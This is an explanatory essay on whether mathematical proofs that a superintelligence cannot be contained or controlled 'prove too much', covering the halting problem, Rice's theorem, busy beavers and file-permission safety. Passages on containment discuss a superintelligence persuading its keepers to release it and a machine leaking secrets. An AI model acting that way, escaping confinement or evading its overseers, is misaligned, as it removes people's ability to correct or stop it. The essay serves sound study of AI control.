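# The objection that proofs of AI uncontrollability prove too much

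## What the proofs claim and what the objection says

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far outperforms the best human minds in almost every field. Several authors have argued, using results about the limits of computation and proof that go back to the 1930s, that people could not control such a system even in principle. They say the obstacle is mathematical, so more money, time or engineering skill would not remove it. One reply is that these arguments prove too much. The same mathematical limits apply to ordinary software and, on some versions of the reasoning, to employees, companies and children, yet people control all of these tolerably well. If an argument implies that people cannot control them, it either contains a mistake or proves less than it appears to.

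### The three claims

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm humans. They call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks its actions whenever there is reason to predict harm and permits them otherwise. Such a strategy needs a reliable test for harm, and no fully general test exists. They apply this result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, so containing it would require a fully general test. They allow for approximate tests, which at best could make the error rate arbitrarily small but never zero.

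In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) makes a different claim, that a person cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any person, even when the person knows the system's final goals. He grants that people can still make better-than-random forecasts, and that outcomes are often easier to foresee than the steps towards them. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, did not know which move it would make each turn, but they could predict that it would try to win. He concludes that AI will never be 100% safe, though people can make it safer.

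Yampolskiy (2016) had already made a broader claim in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*. A verifier is whatever checks a proof or a program, such as a mathematician, a community of referees or a piece of software. Since every verifier needs a verifier of its own, no check ever yields complete certainty. He applies this limit to mathematical proofs, software, intelligent agents and all formal systems, but adds that one can still have as much assurance as one is willing to commit the resources for. Anyone who objects that the argument proves too much hardly needs to find a parallel case, because the claim already covers all of mathematics, as well as the paper itself. In his acknowledgements, Yampolskiy concedes that his own argument is not guaranteed to be correct, "but probably is".

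### Undecidability, with one small program

The claim about harm depends on undecidability, and Yampolskiy cites an undecidability theorem to support both of his claims. A small program is enough to explain undecidability.

The program takes the even numbers in order, starting from 4, and looks for two prime numbers that add up to each one (2 + 2 for 4, 3 + 3 for 6, 3 + 5 for 8). If it reaches an even number with no such pair, it stops. Otherwise it runs forever. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742, in effect, that it never stops, and for more than two and a half centuries mathematicians failed to prove him right or wrong. Running the program would settle the question only if it stopped, because a program that is still running after a year might stop later.

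The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program and every input. If somebody had such an algorithm, she could use it to write a program, called Contrary, that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If the algorithm answers "stops", Contrary loops for ever, and if it answers "never stops", Contrary stops at once. When Contrary is run on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the algorithm answers, so the algorithm is wrong in at least this case. A yes-or-no question is undecidable when, as here, no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input.

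Undecidability is a property of the whole collection of programs. For the prime-number program alone, a correct algorithm certainly exists. It is either the one that always prints "stops" or the one that always prints "never stops", and the only difficulty is knowing which. For many other programs the answer is obvious. Alfonseca and colleagues note in their glossary that the theorem does not rule out predicting that a particular program will halt.

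Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends Turing's result from stopping to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. For example, if the small program printed "yes" when it found an even number with no pair, whether it ever printed "yes" would depend on whether its search ever ended. The same change can be made to any other search, so a general method for telling which programs ever print "yes" would also tell us which searches end, and Turing showed that no general method does that. Alfonseca and colleagues word the theorem more loosely, as covering any non-trivial property of a machine. That is too broad, because we can tell whether any program is more than a hundred lines long by counting the lines. One of their examples does fit the theorem. No algorithm can tell, for every program,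 whether it accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should.

The same paper also relies on the notion of a universal machine, which can carry out any program given to it. An ordinary laptop qualifies, if one ignores the limit on its memory. While explaining what a superintelligence could do, Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's 1948 remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. The remark also invites the objection, because laptops and people share a feature on which the paper rests its case against containing a superintelligence.

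### How a proves-too-much objection works

The classic example is Anselm of Canterbury's argument for the existence of God in his *Proslogion* of 1078. Anselm defined God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. Someone who denies that God exists still understands those words, so God exists at least in that person's mind. But a being that also exists in reality is greater than one that exists only in the mind. If God existed only in the mind, one could conceive of something greater, which contradicts the definition. Anselm concluded that God exists in reality.

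Gaunilo, a Benedictine monk of Marmoutier Abbey in Tours, answered Anselm with the example of an island more excellent than any other. We understand the description, so the island exists in the mind. An island that exists in reality is more excellent than one that exists only in the mind. By Anselm's reasoning, then, the island must also exist in reality.

Laid out in steps, the objection runs like this:

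1. An argument goes from premises about one thing (God, a superintelligence) to a conclusion about it.
2. The same premises are just as plausible when one puts some other thing, the parallel case, in its place.
3. So if the argument is good for the original, it is good for the parallel case.
4. The conclusion is false of the parallel case. There is no such island.
5. So the argument is not good for the original either. Some premise is false, or some inference does not follow.

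Neither the last line nor Gaunilo's island identifies the faulty premise or inference. About seven hundred years later, Immanuel Kant offered the best-known diagnosis, that existence is not a property that makes a thing greater, but philosophers who agree that Anselm went wrong still disagree about where. The objection also does not show that the original conclusion is false. Gaunilo, a monk, believed in God and thought only that Anselm's argument was a bad way to prove God's existence. Someone can likewise reject every proof of uncontrollability and still expect, on other grounds, that a superintelligence would escape human control.

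Turing made an early objection of this kind about machines. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains statements that the system can neither prove nor refute. By similar reasoning, for any particular computing machine there are questions that it will answer wrongly or not at all. Critics took this to show that machines have a limitation that human minds lack, and so cannot think as people do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replied that people had only asserted, without proof, that human minds lack this limitation. If human minds have the same limits and still think, then the limits don't rule out thinking. Turing's version is more cautious than Gaunilo's, which used an island that plainly does not exist. Turing did not claim to know that minds have Gödelian limits, but left his opponents to show that they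 don't.

### Three ways to answer it

*The Uncontrollability of AI*, a short popular essay by Yampolskiy in Daily Philosophy, offers a paradox about an AI that is ordered to "Disobey!" The AI violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys, so either way it is out of control. A dutiful clerk given the same order could not comply either, but nobody would conclude that she is out of control. The faulty step is easy to find in this case. The paradox works only if control means the power to have every order carried out, including contradictory ones, and no one has that power over anything.

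Most cases are harder, and a defender of the proofs has three possible replies. One is to find a relevant difference, meaning a feature that the argument depends on and that superintelligence has but the parallel case lacks. Anselm replied this way, insisting that his reasoning applied only to that than which nothing greater can be conceived, and not to any island. A superintelligence would differ from a clerk in many ways, but a difference that plays no part in the proof does not answer the objection.

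Alfonseca and colleagues look for such a difference when they discuss smartphones. They observe that nobody can prove that opening an application will not set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people open applications every day without causing one. They find it "not obvious" that this practical safety would carry over to superintelligence, partly because it is harder to make assumptions about systems that learn. This worry is sensible, but it is not part of the theorem, and they acknowledge that computability theory cannot settle the question. Differences can also favour the optimist. Tobias Baumann, whom Yampolskiy (2022) quotes at length in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that designers can set an artificial agent's goals and internal structure, which no company can do with its staff.

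A defender can also accept the conclusion for the parallel case, as Yampolskiy does for human beings. He writes that the uncontrollability of AI is very likely true, "as can be shown via reduction to the ...". The idea seems to be that people are not controllable in the required sense, so a machine with at least human abilities will not be either. This position is consistent, but its defender must then explain why uncontrollable AI would be so much worse than uncontrollable people, who have long worked together in offices without catastrophe.

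Yampolskiy does not extend the concession to all software. He says a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe is in every sense fully controllable, because one can verify it from its source code. This is hard to reconcile with his 2016 claim that completely accurate verification is impossible even in theory, for software as for proofs. If the need to verify the verifier rules out full control of a superintelligence, it also rules out full control of the tic-tac-toe program.

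The remaining option is to weaken the conclusion until it is true of the parallel case. For example, "nobody can control a clerk" is false, but it can be weakened to "nobody can have a guarantee about a clerk", which is true and would surprise few employers. The objection does not apply to a proof with the weaker conclusion, but such a proof gives much less reason for alarm.

### Full control and everyday control

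The word "control" has two meanings here. Full control is a guarantee that a system will never do anything its controllers don't allow. Everyday control means keeping a system's behaviour acceptable most of the time and correcting failures, without a guarantee.

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. She argues from five constraints, including the halting problem and the limits of verification, that no one could have such control over a superintelligence.

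By this definition, no employer has ever had complete control of an employee. Take a payroll clerk with twenty years of blameless service. Her manager can predict that the salaries will go out on the last Friday of the month, but not the wording of her emails, the order in which she will open her files or the week in which she will resign, so she is not fully predictable. Total adherence under all possible scenarios is even less attainable, because she might misread a new rule, pay everybody twice while working with a fever, or give in to a blackmailer who threatens her children. The company still relies on her, and with good reason. It caps the sums she can pay out alone, has a colleague countersign the rest, and has auditors check the books once a year. If she steals, the company can dismiss her and call the police.

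One of Haider's two conditions, total adherence, can also hold without the other, predictability. A correctly written chess program can play moves that its author would never have thought of and still never make an illegal one. The author cannot predict its play but does have total adherence to the rules of chess. So a proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence does not by itself prove that they cannot fully control it, because it can be possible to guarantee what a system will never do without predicting what it will do. An argument from unpredictability to uncontrollability has to add a reason why the guarantee would require the prediction.

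The stronger and weaker senses are easy to confuse. In the abstract of his 2022 paper, Yampolskiy claims that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled", but in the conclusions he drops "fully" and calls superintelligence "uncontrollable to begin with". The payroll clerk cannot be fully controlled either, but is not uncontrollable in any ordinary sense of the word. The objection therefore has force against the stronger claim and very little against the weaker one.

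Haider keeps to the weaker conclusion when she turns to practice. She recommends giving up on complete control in favour of risk management: monitoring systems while they run, keeping people in a position to intervene, and catching deviations before they grow. This is everyday control, much as the payroll department practises it. Yampolskiy also wants researchers to keep making AI safer, but he does not think the result could be safe enough, because where the survival of humanity is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". Humanity might not survive a single failure by a superintelligence, whereas a company can survive a dishonest clerk. If so, this is an important difference between the two cases, but it concerns how much harm losing control would do, which the three claims about harm tests, prediction and verification do not address. Supporting it requires evidence about how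 badly such a system could fail and whether anyone would have time to correct it.

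## Ordinary programs and the undecidability proof

Ordinary software is the closest parallel case to the undecidability proof, because Alfonseca and colleagues prove their theorem for programs in general and only then apply it to superintelligence. If their reasoning rules out control of anything, it should rule out control of the programs on a laptop.

### The harm theorem, with a file in place of humanity

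The proof uses three functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and an input D and returns whether running R on D would harm humans. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks the run if the result is yes and allows it otherwise. HaltHarm(T, I) takes any program T and input I, runs T on I, and calls HarmHumans() if that run ends. HarmHumans() is a routine that harms humans in a finite time.

Alfonseca and colleagues don't specify what HarmHumans() does, and their proof doesn't depend on it. We can replace that function with a routine that deletes one file, such as the only copy of a student's thesis.

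| Step | Harming humans | Deleting the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suppose a perfect checker exists. | Harm(R, D) is right about every program and input. | Delete(R, D) is right about every program and input. |
| 2. Write a test program. | HaltHarm runs T on I, then harms humans. | HaltDelete runs T on I, then deletes the thesis. |
| 3. Ask when it does the deed. | It harms humans only if T stops on I, and always in that case. | It deletes the thesis only if T stops on I, and always in that case. |
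| 4. Apply the checker to the test program. | Harm's answer tells us whether T stops on I. | Delete's answer tells us whether T stops on I. |
| 5. Compare with Turing's theorem. | No algorithm can tell us that for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist. | No algorithm can tell us that for every T and I, so Delete cannot exist. |

The same proof works for ordinary programs, with another act in place of harm. It requires only that a program can do the act in a finite time and that running T does not already do it. Alfonseca and colleagues meet the second requirement by noting that a Turing machine, the idealised computer of Turing's proof, has no contact with the outside world. On a laptop, one can meet it by running T without access to the disk.

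If the prime-number program that tests Goldbach's conjecture ended with a line that deletes the student's thesis, it would reach that line only if the conjecture were false. She has no guarantee that this will never happen, but she can still leave the program running, because she can be sure it won't delete the thesis before she submits it. Computer searches have confirmed the conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10^18, and a laptop that tested a million even numbers a second would need about 60,000 years to get through that range.

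### From all programs to one machine

So far the theorem is about all pairs of programs and inputs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program on any input and has at least one explicit operation that harms humans in a finite time (Assumption 2). They conclude from this that the containment problem is incomputable (Corollary 3), meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

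If we again replace harm with deletion, a laptop meets these conditions because it is a universal machine and its operating system has a delete command. By the same corollary, nobody can contain a laptop with respect to deleting files. This is true in the paper's sense of "contain", but it has never been a problem for laptop owners. It means that no version of Control can stop every program that would delete the thesis while allowing every other program.

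They can have a version that makes mistakes in only one direction. A cautious Control would run only programs that somebody had proved unable to delete the thesis. It would block many harmless programs, probably including the prime search, but it would never let the thesis be lost. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for a small error rate without separating false alarms from missed harms, and the theorem leaves room for a controller that misses no harms. A controller that blocked nearly everything a superintelligence proposed would be safe, but there would be little reason to build the superintelligence.

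The student can also protect her thesis without predicting what a program will do. Harm has to give its answer before the program runs. But if she copies the thesis to a second disk and puts the disk in a drawer, no program on the laptop can delete the copy. Alternatively, the operating system can intercept each delete command and ask her to confirm it. HaltDelete can then run T for any length of time, and if T halts, the laptop will ask her for permission before deleting the thesis. The theorem doesn't apply to either precaution, because under Assumption 2 the machine already has a working means of harm.

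Such precautions might fail against a superintelligence, which could talk somebody into fetching the disk from the drawer. Alfonseca and colleagues mention this danger earlier in their paper, citing an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, showed that a confined AI might persuade its keepers to release it. The danger of persuasion is a good reason to worry about confinement, but the proof doesn't rely on it.

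The corollary also covers people, if Turing was right that a man with pencil and paper is a universal machine. Suppose a sheet of instructions tells a clerk to work through program T by hand and, if he ever finishes, to shred a contract. No algorithm can tell, for every such sheet, whether a perfectly obedient clerk would shred the contract, but his manager can still prevent it by locking the contract in a safe.

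### Any program and this program

A month after the paper appeared in a journal, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem, which it traces to Rice's 1953 work, but disputes its relevance. No procedure can predict the behaviour of every program, but engineers want to know about particular programs. If a program prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, anyone who reads the code can predict what it will do. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet we have a proof of Pythagoras' theorem.

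The point is correct, but it needs a qualification that CSER only partly supplies. A single program can raise the same difficulty if it runs other programs. The software that runs Python code on a laptop, for instance, is one program, but its input can be any Python script, and no algorithm can tell for every script whether the software will delete the thesis. Assumption 2 makes a superintelligence resemble the Python software, so replying that we only care about this one program isn't yet enough.

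CSER therefore also disputes the assumption, arguing that designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. Even a system that surpassed people in every task they routinely face would not need to execute them, since those tasks are not arbitrary. A person could in principle carry out any program with a pencil, but people act for reasons, and CSER doubts that a machine that systematically ran arbitrary programs should be called superintelligent.

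This part of the reply reveals a difference between being able to do something and doing it. The question "will this machine do harm?" is as hard as the halting problem only if the machine actually runs T on I, and then does harm if T stops, whenever its input calls for it. The Python software does this because it carries out whatever script it receives. A superintelligence that could run HaltHarm but refused would still be universal in the sense of Assumption 2, but its refusal might be quite easy to predict.

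Alfonseca and colleagues had considered restricting the class of programs before CSER published its reply. They acknowledge that formal verification works for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, and that engineers use it for safety-critical tasks such as train scheduling. But they claim that this approach "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence". They argue that superintelligent machines would be written in Turing-complete languages (languages that can express any program), have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as input. They think this is unavoidable if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

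The appeal to programming languages is weak because how hard a program is to verify depends on what that particular program does. Tic-tac-toe is no harder to verify when it is written in a Turing-complete language, and researchers have proved the correctness of far larger programs, including the core of an operating system. A useful program that runs arbitrary code also doesn't have to be dangerous in every respect. A web browser runs scripts from strangers, but the language of those scripts has no command for deleting a user's files without her permission. Browsers sometimes have bugs that let a script bypass this limit, and engineers find and fix them one at a time.

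The appeal to the state of the world is stronger. Proving that a program never deletes a certain file requires an exact description of the file system. Proving that it never worsens an epidemic would require an exact description of epidemics and of how people respond to advice. Such a description may well be beyond anyone, but the difficulty is in describing the world, and it would remain even if the halting problem were decidable. CSER similarly grants that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are hard to foresee in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

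### Confidence without proof

Alfonseca and colleagues come close to raising the proves-too-much objection themselves when they discuss smartphones. They recall Arthur C. Clarke's *Dial F for Frankenstein*, a 1965 story in which the world's linked telephones take command of society. They observe that telephones and computers have long been linked and nothing of the kind has happened. Although the problem of predicting what a program will do is unsolvable in general, they conclude that we can be confident that we are "not in one of the troublesome cases".

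Their claim that we have no way of proving an app harmless is probably true, but it doesn't follow from their theorem, which establishes nothing about any particular app. We lack a proof because nobody has written down exactly what it would mean for an app to set off a nuclear war, and because an app depends on a lot of other software that nobody has verified. Someone who wrote a precise specification for a simple calculator app might well be able to prove that the app met it.

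Confidence in ordinary apps rests on a long record of using them without catastrophe. We have no such record for superintelligence, so the authors reasonably doubt whether practical safety would carry over. That doubt would be just as reasonable if every question about programs were decidable. Passengers are right to want test flights of a new kind of aircraft because it has no safety record, not because of undecidability.

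### Where Rice's theorem does not reach

Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that we might not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because whether a machine is superintelligent is undecidable too. The physicist Matthew Fox disputes this in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), pointing out that the theorem covers only a machine's outputs, not how it arrives at them. For example, the theorem applies to whether a program sorts lists correctly, but not to whether it sorts them within a second, because a programmer can slow the program down with pointless loops without changing its outputs. Fox suspects that intelligence depends partly on speed, and imagines a ChatGPT that took a year over each reply. If he is right, Rice's theorem does not show that intelligence is undecidable.

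He avoids claiming that a question is decidable just because Rice's theorem does not cover it. One of his examples is whether a machine has exactly *n* states (roughly, *n* rows in its table of instructions) and stops on every input. Two machines can compute the same thing with different numbers of states, so Rice's theorem does not apply. But anyone who could answer the question for every *n* could count a machine's states and answer it for that number to find out whether the machine always stops, which would contradict Turing's theorem.

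Fox reads Alfonseca and colleagues as defining a contained machine as one that never gives a harmful output, and he grants that containment in this sense is undecidable. He prefers a stricter definition, under which the machine must also leak nothing dangerous while it runs. A machine could leak a secret, for example, by writing it in memory and erasing it before answering. Two machines with the same outputs can differ in whether they leak, so Rice's theorem does not apply to this definition, and Fox concludes that it is an open question whether the stricter kind of containment is decidable.

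The HaltHarm construction appears to rule out a general test for containment. It uses a machine that runs program T on input I, in a code that never spells out the secret, and then writes the secret down. The machine leaks the secret if and only if T halts, so a general test for leaks would solve the halting problem. The proof of the harm theorem is equally direct and doesn't use Rice's theorem. Fox has corrected an overstatement in the paper, but his correction doesn't make a general containment test possible.

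His attention to time is more useful in practice. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever delete the thesis, but one can decide whether any program will do so within its first billion steps on a given input by running a copy for that long on a machine that holds only a dummy file. The test takes about as long as the run it predicts, but a student who must submit on Friday doesn't need to know what the program would do after that.

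### Building from proved parts

Even if nobody can test every program, a designer can choose to build only programs of a kind that she can test. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose to do this for AI. They represent human values by a judge function, a program that takes an input and the AI's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They agree that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI will always satisfy the judge. But a designer can start with a finite set of components that she has proved to have the desired property, and join them only by operations that preserve it. Every one of the infinitely many systems she can build this way will have the property. For example, if neither of two programs can delete the thesis, then a program that runs one and then the other can't delete it either.

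Melo and colleagues care most about whether a system stops. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, on each input, so it always finishes. If the input is *L* bits long, one could in principle try all 2^*L* inputs and check every output against the judge. This makes the question decidable, but not practical to answer. For a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels, *L* is 784, and the number of possible inputs has 237 digits. They therefore suggest checking each output as the system produces it and substituting a harmless stock answer whenever the judge rejects one. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, provided the network always finishes and so produces something to check.

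The problem returns when a model runs in a loop. A language model writes a text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, and nothing guarantees that it will, so developers cap the number of pieces. Turning the model into an agent puts it inside another loop, in which it acts, observes the result and acts again. A judge that approves each output separately has not approved the whole sequence, which may never end. Melo and colleagues would cap this loop too, with a counter that forces the agent into a final state. They admit that guaranteed stopping makes alignment decidable without making any system aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge function. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the proposal, presents it as support for Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro,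 who argue that people can control advanced AI only if they build it to be provably safe.

The proposal weakens the claim that restricted classes of program are useless. A language model with a cap on its output belongs to the restricted class of programs that always stop, and people find many uses for it. It is less clear whether an agent could cure diseases or run a power grid under a fixed cap, but the cap could be years long.

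Strictly speaking, every real computer already belongs to such a class. A machine with *M* bits of memory has only 2^*M* possible states, so without new input it must eventually stop or repeat itself, and a large enough computer could work out which. Melo and colleagues reply that checking the larger computer would require a still larger one, and that the calculation would be infeasible anyway, since even a million bits allow 2^1,000,000 states. They are right in practice, but this means the obstacle for any physical machine, whether a laptop or a superintelligence, is the size of the calculation. The undecidability theorem applies only to an idealised machine with unlimited memory.

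Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answers Melo and colleagues in a preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that safety is decidable for one fixed, finite system, though checking it may take impossibly long. He then relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can take any precisely stated safety property and decide whether all finite systems have it. He argues that a designer needs an answer for all finite systems because an AI that rewrites itself may become any of them.

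He also proves a theorem about programs that modify themselves by a fixed rule. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and some further technical conditions hold, then no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether applying the rule once will leave the program's safety status unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita describes this as Rice's theorem applied one level up. He concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general.

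The theorem seems sound, but the conclusion goes beyond it. Suppose a program rewrites itself every day, so that version 1 prints "1", version 2 prints "2", and so on. What it computes keeps changing, yet a simple proof shows that no version will ever delete the thesis. Gumbau Mezquita has moved from all programs under a rule to one particular series of programs, the step that CSER criticised. He could fairly answer that the number-printing program follows a pattern fixed in advance, and that an AI free to redesign itself would give us no such pattern to reason from. But then his result is a reason to limit how an AI may redesign itself, much as companies test each browser update before releasing it. He says himself that the result does not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

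### Busy beavers

To show how hard containment would be in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues use a game that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The players are Turing machines with *n* states that read and write two symbols on an endless, initially blank tape. A busy beaver is a machine that leaves the most marks on the tape among those that eventually stop. A related number, S(*n*), is the largest number of steps that any *n*-state machine takes before it stops. If we could compute S(*n*) for every *n*, we could solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, because a machine still running after S(*n*) steps will never stop. That version of the problem is also undecidable, so no algorithm computes S(*n*) for every *n*.

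When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, mathematicians knew the answer only for machines with up to four states. The five-state record holder, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered in 1989, stops after 47,176,870 steps, but people believed, and could not prove, that about 40 other five-state machines would run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues inferred that if such tiny machines are so hard to analyse, a superintelligent machine with an arbitrarily large number of states must be harder. They also drew a more careful lesson from Radó's proof. It shows that the algorithms needed to answer the question must grow more complex without limit as *n* grows, but it does not rule out answering the question for any given *n*.

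*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settles the five-state case, reporting a proof that S(5) is 47,176,870. The proof came from an online collaboration, most of whose contributors had no academic post. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it. A five-state machine can be written down in almost 17 trillion ways, and after discarding duplicates and irrelevant variations the collaboration had 181,385,789 machines left to examine.

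No single method could work for machines of every size, so they wrote a series of programs called deciders, each of which returns "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". If one decider returned "unknown", they passed the machine to the next. Most of the deciders look for a description that fits the machine's starting position, fits the next position whenever it fits the current one, and never fits a position in which the machine stops. If such a description exists, the machine runs forever. The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. The collaboration checked the whole argument with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. The check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

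These methods also count against Alfonseca and colleagues' argument that a checker for harm would have to simulate the program it examines, because the check itself must not cause harm. The deciders can show that a machine will run forever without simulating all of its steps. One of the thirteen holdouts falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps. The proof that it runs forever did not require simulating those steps one at a time, which no computer could do.

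The six-state case is still open. Blanchard and colleagues count about 33 billion six-state machines to examine. In January 2026, the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page, which the same community maintains, listed 1,314 unsettled machines, counting equivalent ones as one. A later count on the wiki reduced this to 608. One of the hardest is Antihydra, whose behaviour can be described by a simple rule that starts with 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number n with 3n/2 and an odd number n with (3n − 1)/2. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra stops only if at some point the list contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

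Nobody knows how to prove that this never happens. On a rough probabilistic estimate, the chance that it does is a decimal point followed by more than 224 million zeros and then a 4. Mathematicians are as confident about Antihydra as phone users are about their apps, and neither group has a proof. Blanchard and colleagues warn that such estimates can mislead, because a bad probabilistic model can imply that a machine will certainly stop even when there is a proof that it never will. They also predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), but they describe this as keeping up a tradition, since Brady's earlier prediction turned out to be wrong.

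Larger machines present worse obstacles than a lack of ideas. The prime search that tests Goldbach's conjecture fits into 25 states, so finding S(25) would be at least as hard as settling the conjecture. A machine with 748 states can search for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. If the theory is consistent, the machine never stops, but by one of Gödel's theorems the theory cannot prove this. So the advice to study one particular program instead of all programs has limits, because standard methods of proof cannot show that some particular programs run forever.

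An engineer who needs a safe component can usually discard a candidate whose behavior they cannot predict and choose another. Finding S(6), by contrast, requires determining whether every six-state machine halts, including machines that nobody would want to use. Engineering is therefore easier than the busy beaver game suggests, because engineers need only find one good design that they understand.

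Antihydra counts against one claim in CSER's reply, that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Nobody designed Antihydra to be hard. It has only six rows of instructions and turned up in a systematic list of all six-state machines. Programs that people write for a purpose, one part at a time, may seldom behave like this, but programs found by search could do so more often. Training a neural network is also a search. It adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Developers fix the network's overall structure beforehand, so a single pass through it always stops. But an agent that runs such a network in a loop, with no cap and with freedom to write and run its own programs, is not guaranteed to stop unless its designers ensure that it does.

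## Virus scanners and file permissions

Researchers proved undecidability theorems of this kind about file permissions in 1976 and about computer viruses in 1984, decades before anyone applied one to superintelligence. People went on using permissions and scanning for viruses. In response to the theorems, permissions specialists looked for designs that they could check completely, while virus specialists settled for checks that sometimes fail.

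### Whether a permission can leak

An operating system keeps a record of who may do what to which file. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represent this record as a table, the access matrix. Each row stands for a subject (a user, or a program acting for one), each column stands for an object (usually a file), and each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. In their example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and then allows Joe to execute Code and read Data:

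| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Only commands can change the matrix. A command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a short list of steps, each of which adds or removes one right, subject or object. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. Commands contain no loops or branches, so they are far simpler than ordinary programs.

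Before Sam lets Joe read Data, he may want to know whether the right could later reach somebody he distrusts. Harrison and colleagues call this the safety question: starting from a given matrix, can any sequence of commands put a given right into a cell that did not have it before? Sam could always give the right away, so they suggest removing him, and anyone else he trusts, from the matrix before asking.

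They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every matrix and every set of commands. Their proof builds a Turing machine out of permissions:

- Each square of the machine's tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
- The symbol on a square is a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state is another right of this kind, and only the subject at the machine's reading head has it.
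- Each of the machine's instructions is a command that checks for the old state and symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones. If the head moves past the last square, the command also creates a new subject.

The right that represents the machine's final state enters the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state. A general test for leaks would therefore solve a form of the halting problem. The harm theorem likewise makes a forbidden event depend on how an arbitrary computation ends.

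If the Turing machine is universal, the construction gives a single set of commands for which no algorithm can answer the safety question for every starting matrix. Asking about one system instead of all systems therefore doesn't always help, as with the software that runs Python scripts.

Harrison and colleagues did find a class of systems for which an algorithm exists, those in which every command takes only one step, so that no command can both create something and assign rights over it. New subjects and files start with no rights recorded for them, and a leak never requires more than one of them. This limits the length of the shortest leak, so an algorithm can try every sequence of commands up to the limit. They put the limit at *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 commands, for *g* kinds of right, *s* subjects and *o* objects. For a matrix the size of Sam and Joe's, with four kinds of right, the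 limit is 61, counting the two subjects as objects too.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a mistake in this proof. It ignores deletions, although under Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's definition a right leaks if it is deleted from a cell and then put back. Tripunitara and Li gave a corrected proof that an algorithm exists, and the mistake does not affect the undecidability theorem. But the one-step restriction is too severe for practice, since on an ordinary system creating a file also makes the creator its owner, which takes two steps.

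Real computers can hold only a limited number of files, so the safety question is decidable for them, but Harrison and colleagues warned that it would still not be easy. They showed that even for systems that can't create anything new, the question is among the hardest that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory. Such questions probably take exponential time.

Harrison and colleagues wrote that the theorem "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, because it only means that those people must consider restricted or individual cases. CSER gave much the same reply to Alfonseca and colleagues 45 years later. Harrison and colleagues also had a precedent. A grammar is ambiguous if some text can be read in two ways, and no algorithm can determine this for every grammar of the type used to define programming languages. Language designers can still avoid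 ambiguity by using a test that every ambiguous grammar fails. Some unambiguous grammars fail it too, but most programming languages have a grammar that passes.

### Designs that people can check

Harrison and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to find a similarly useful class of permission systems. But in the same year, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the take-grant model, in which an algorithm can answer the safety question in time proportional to the size of the system. Snyder explains in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (1980) that researchers developed the model in response to the undecidability result.

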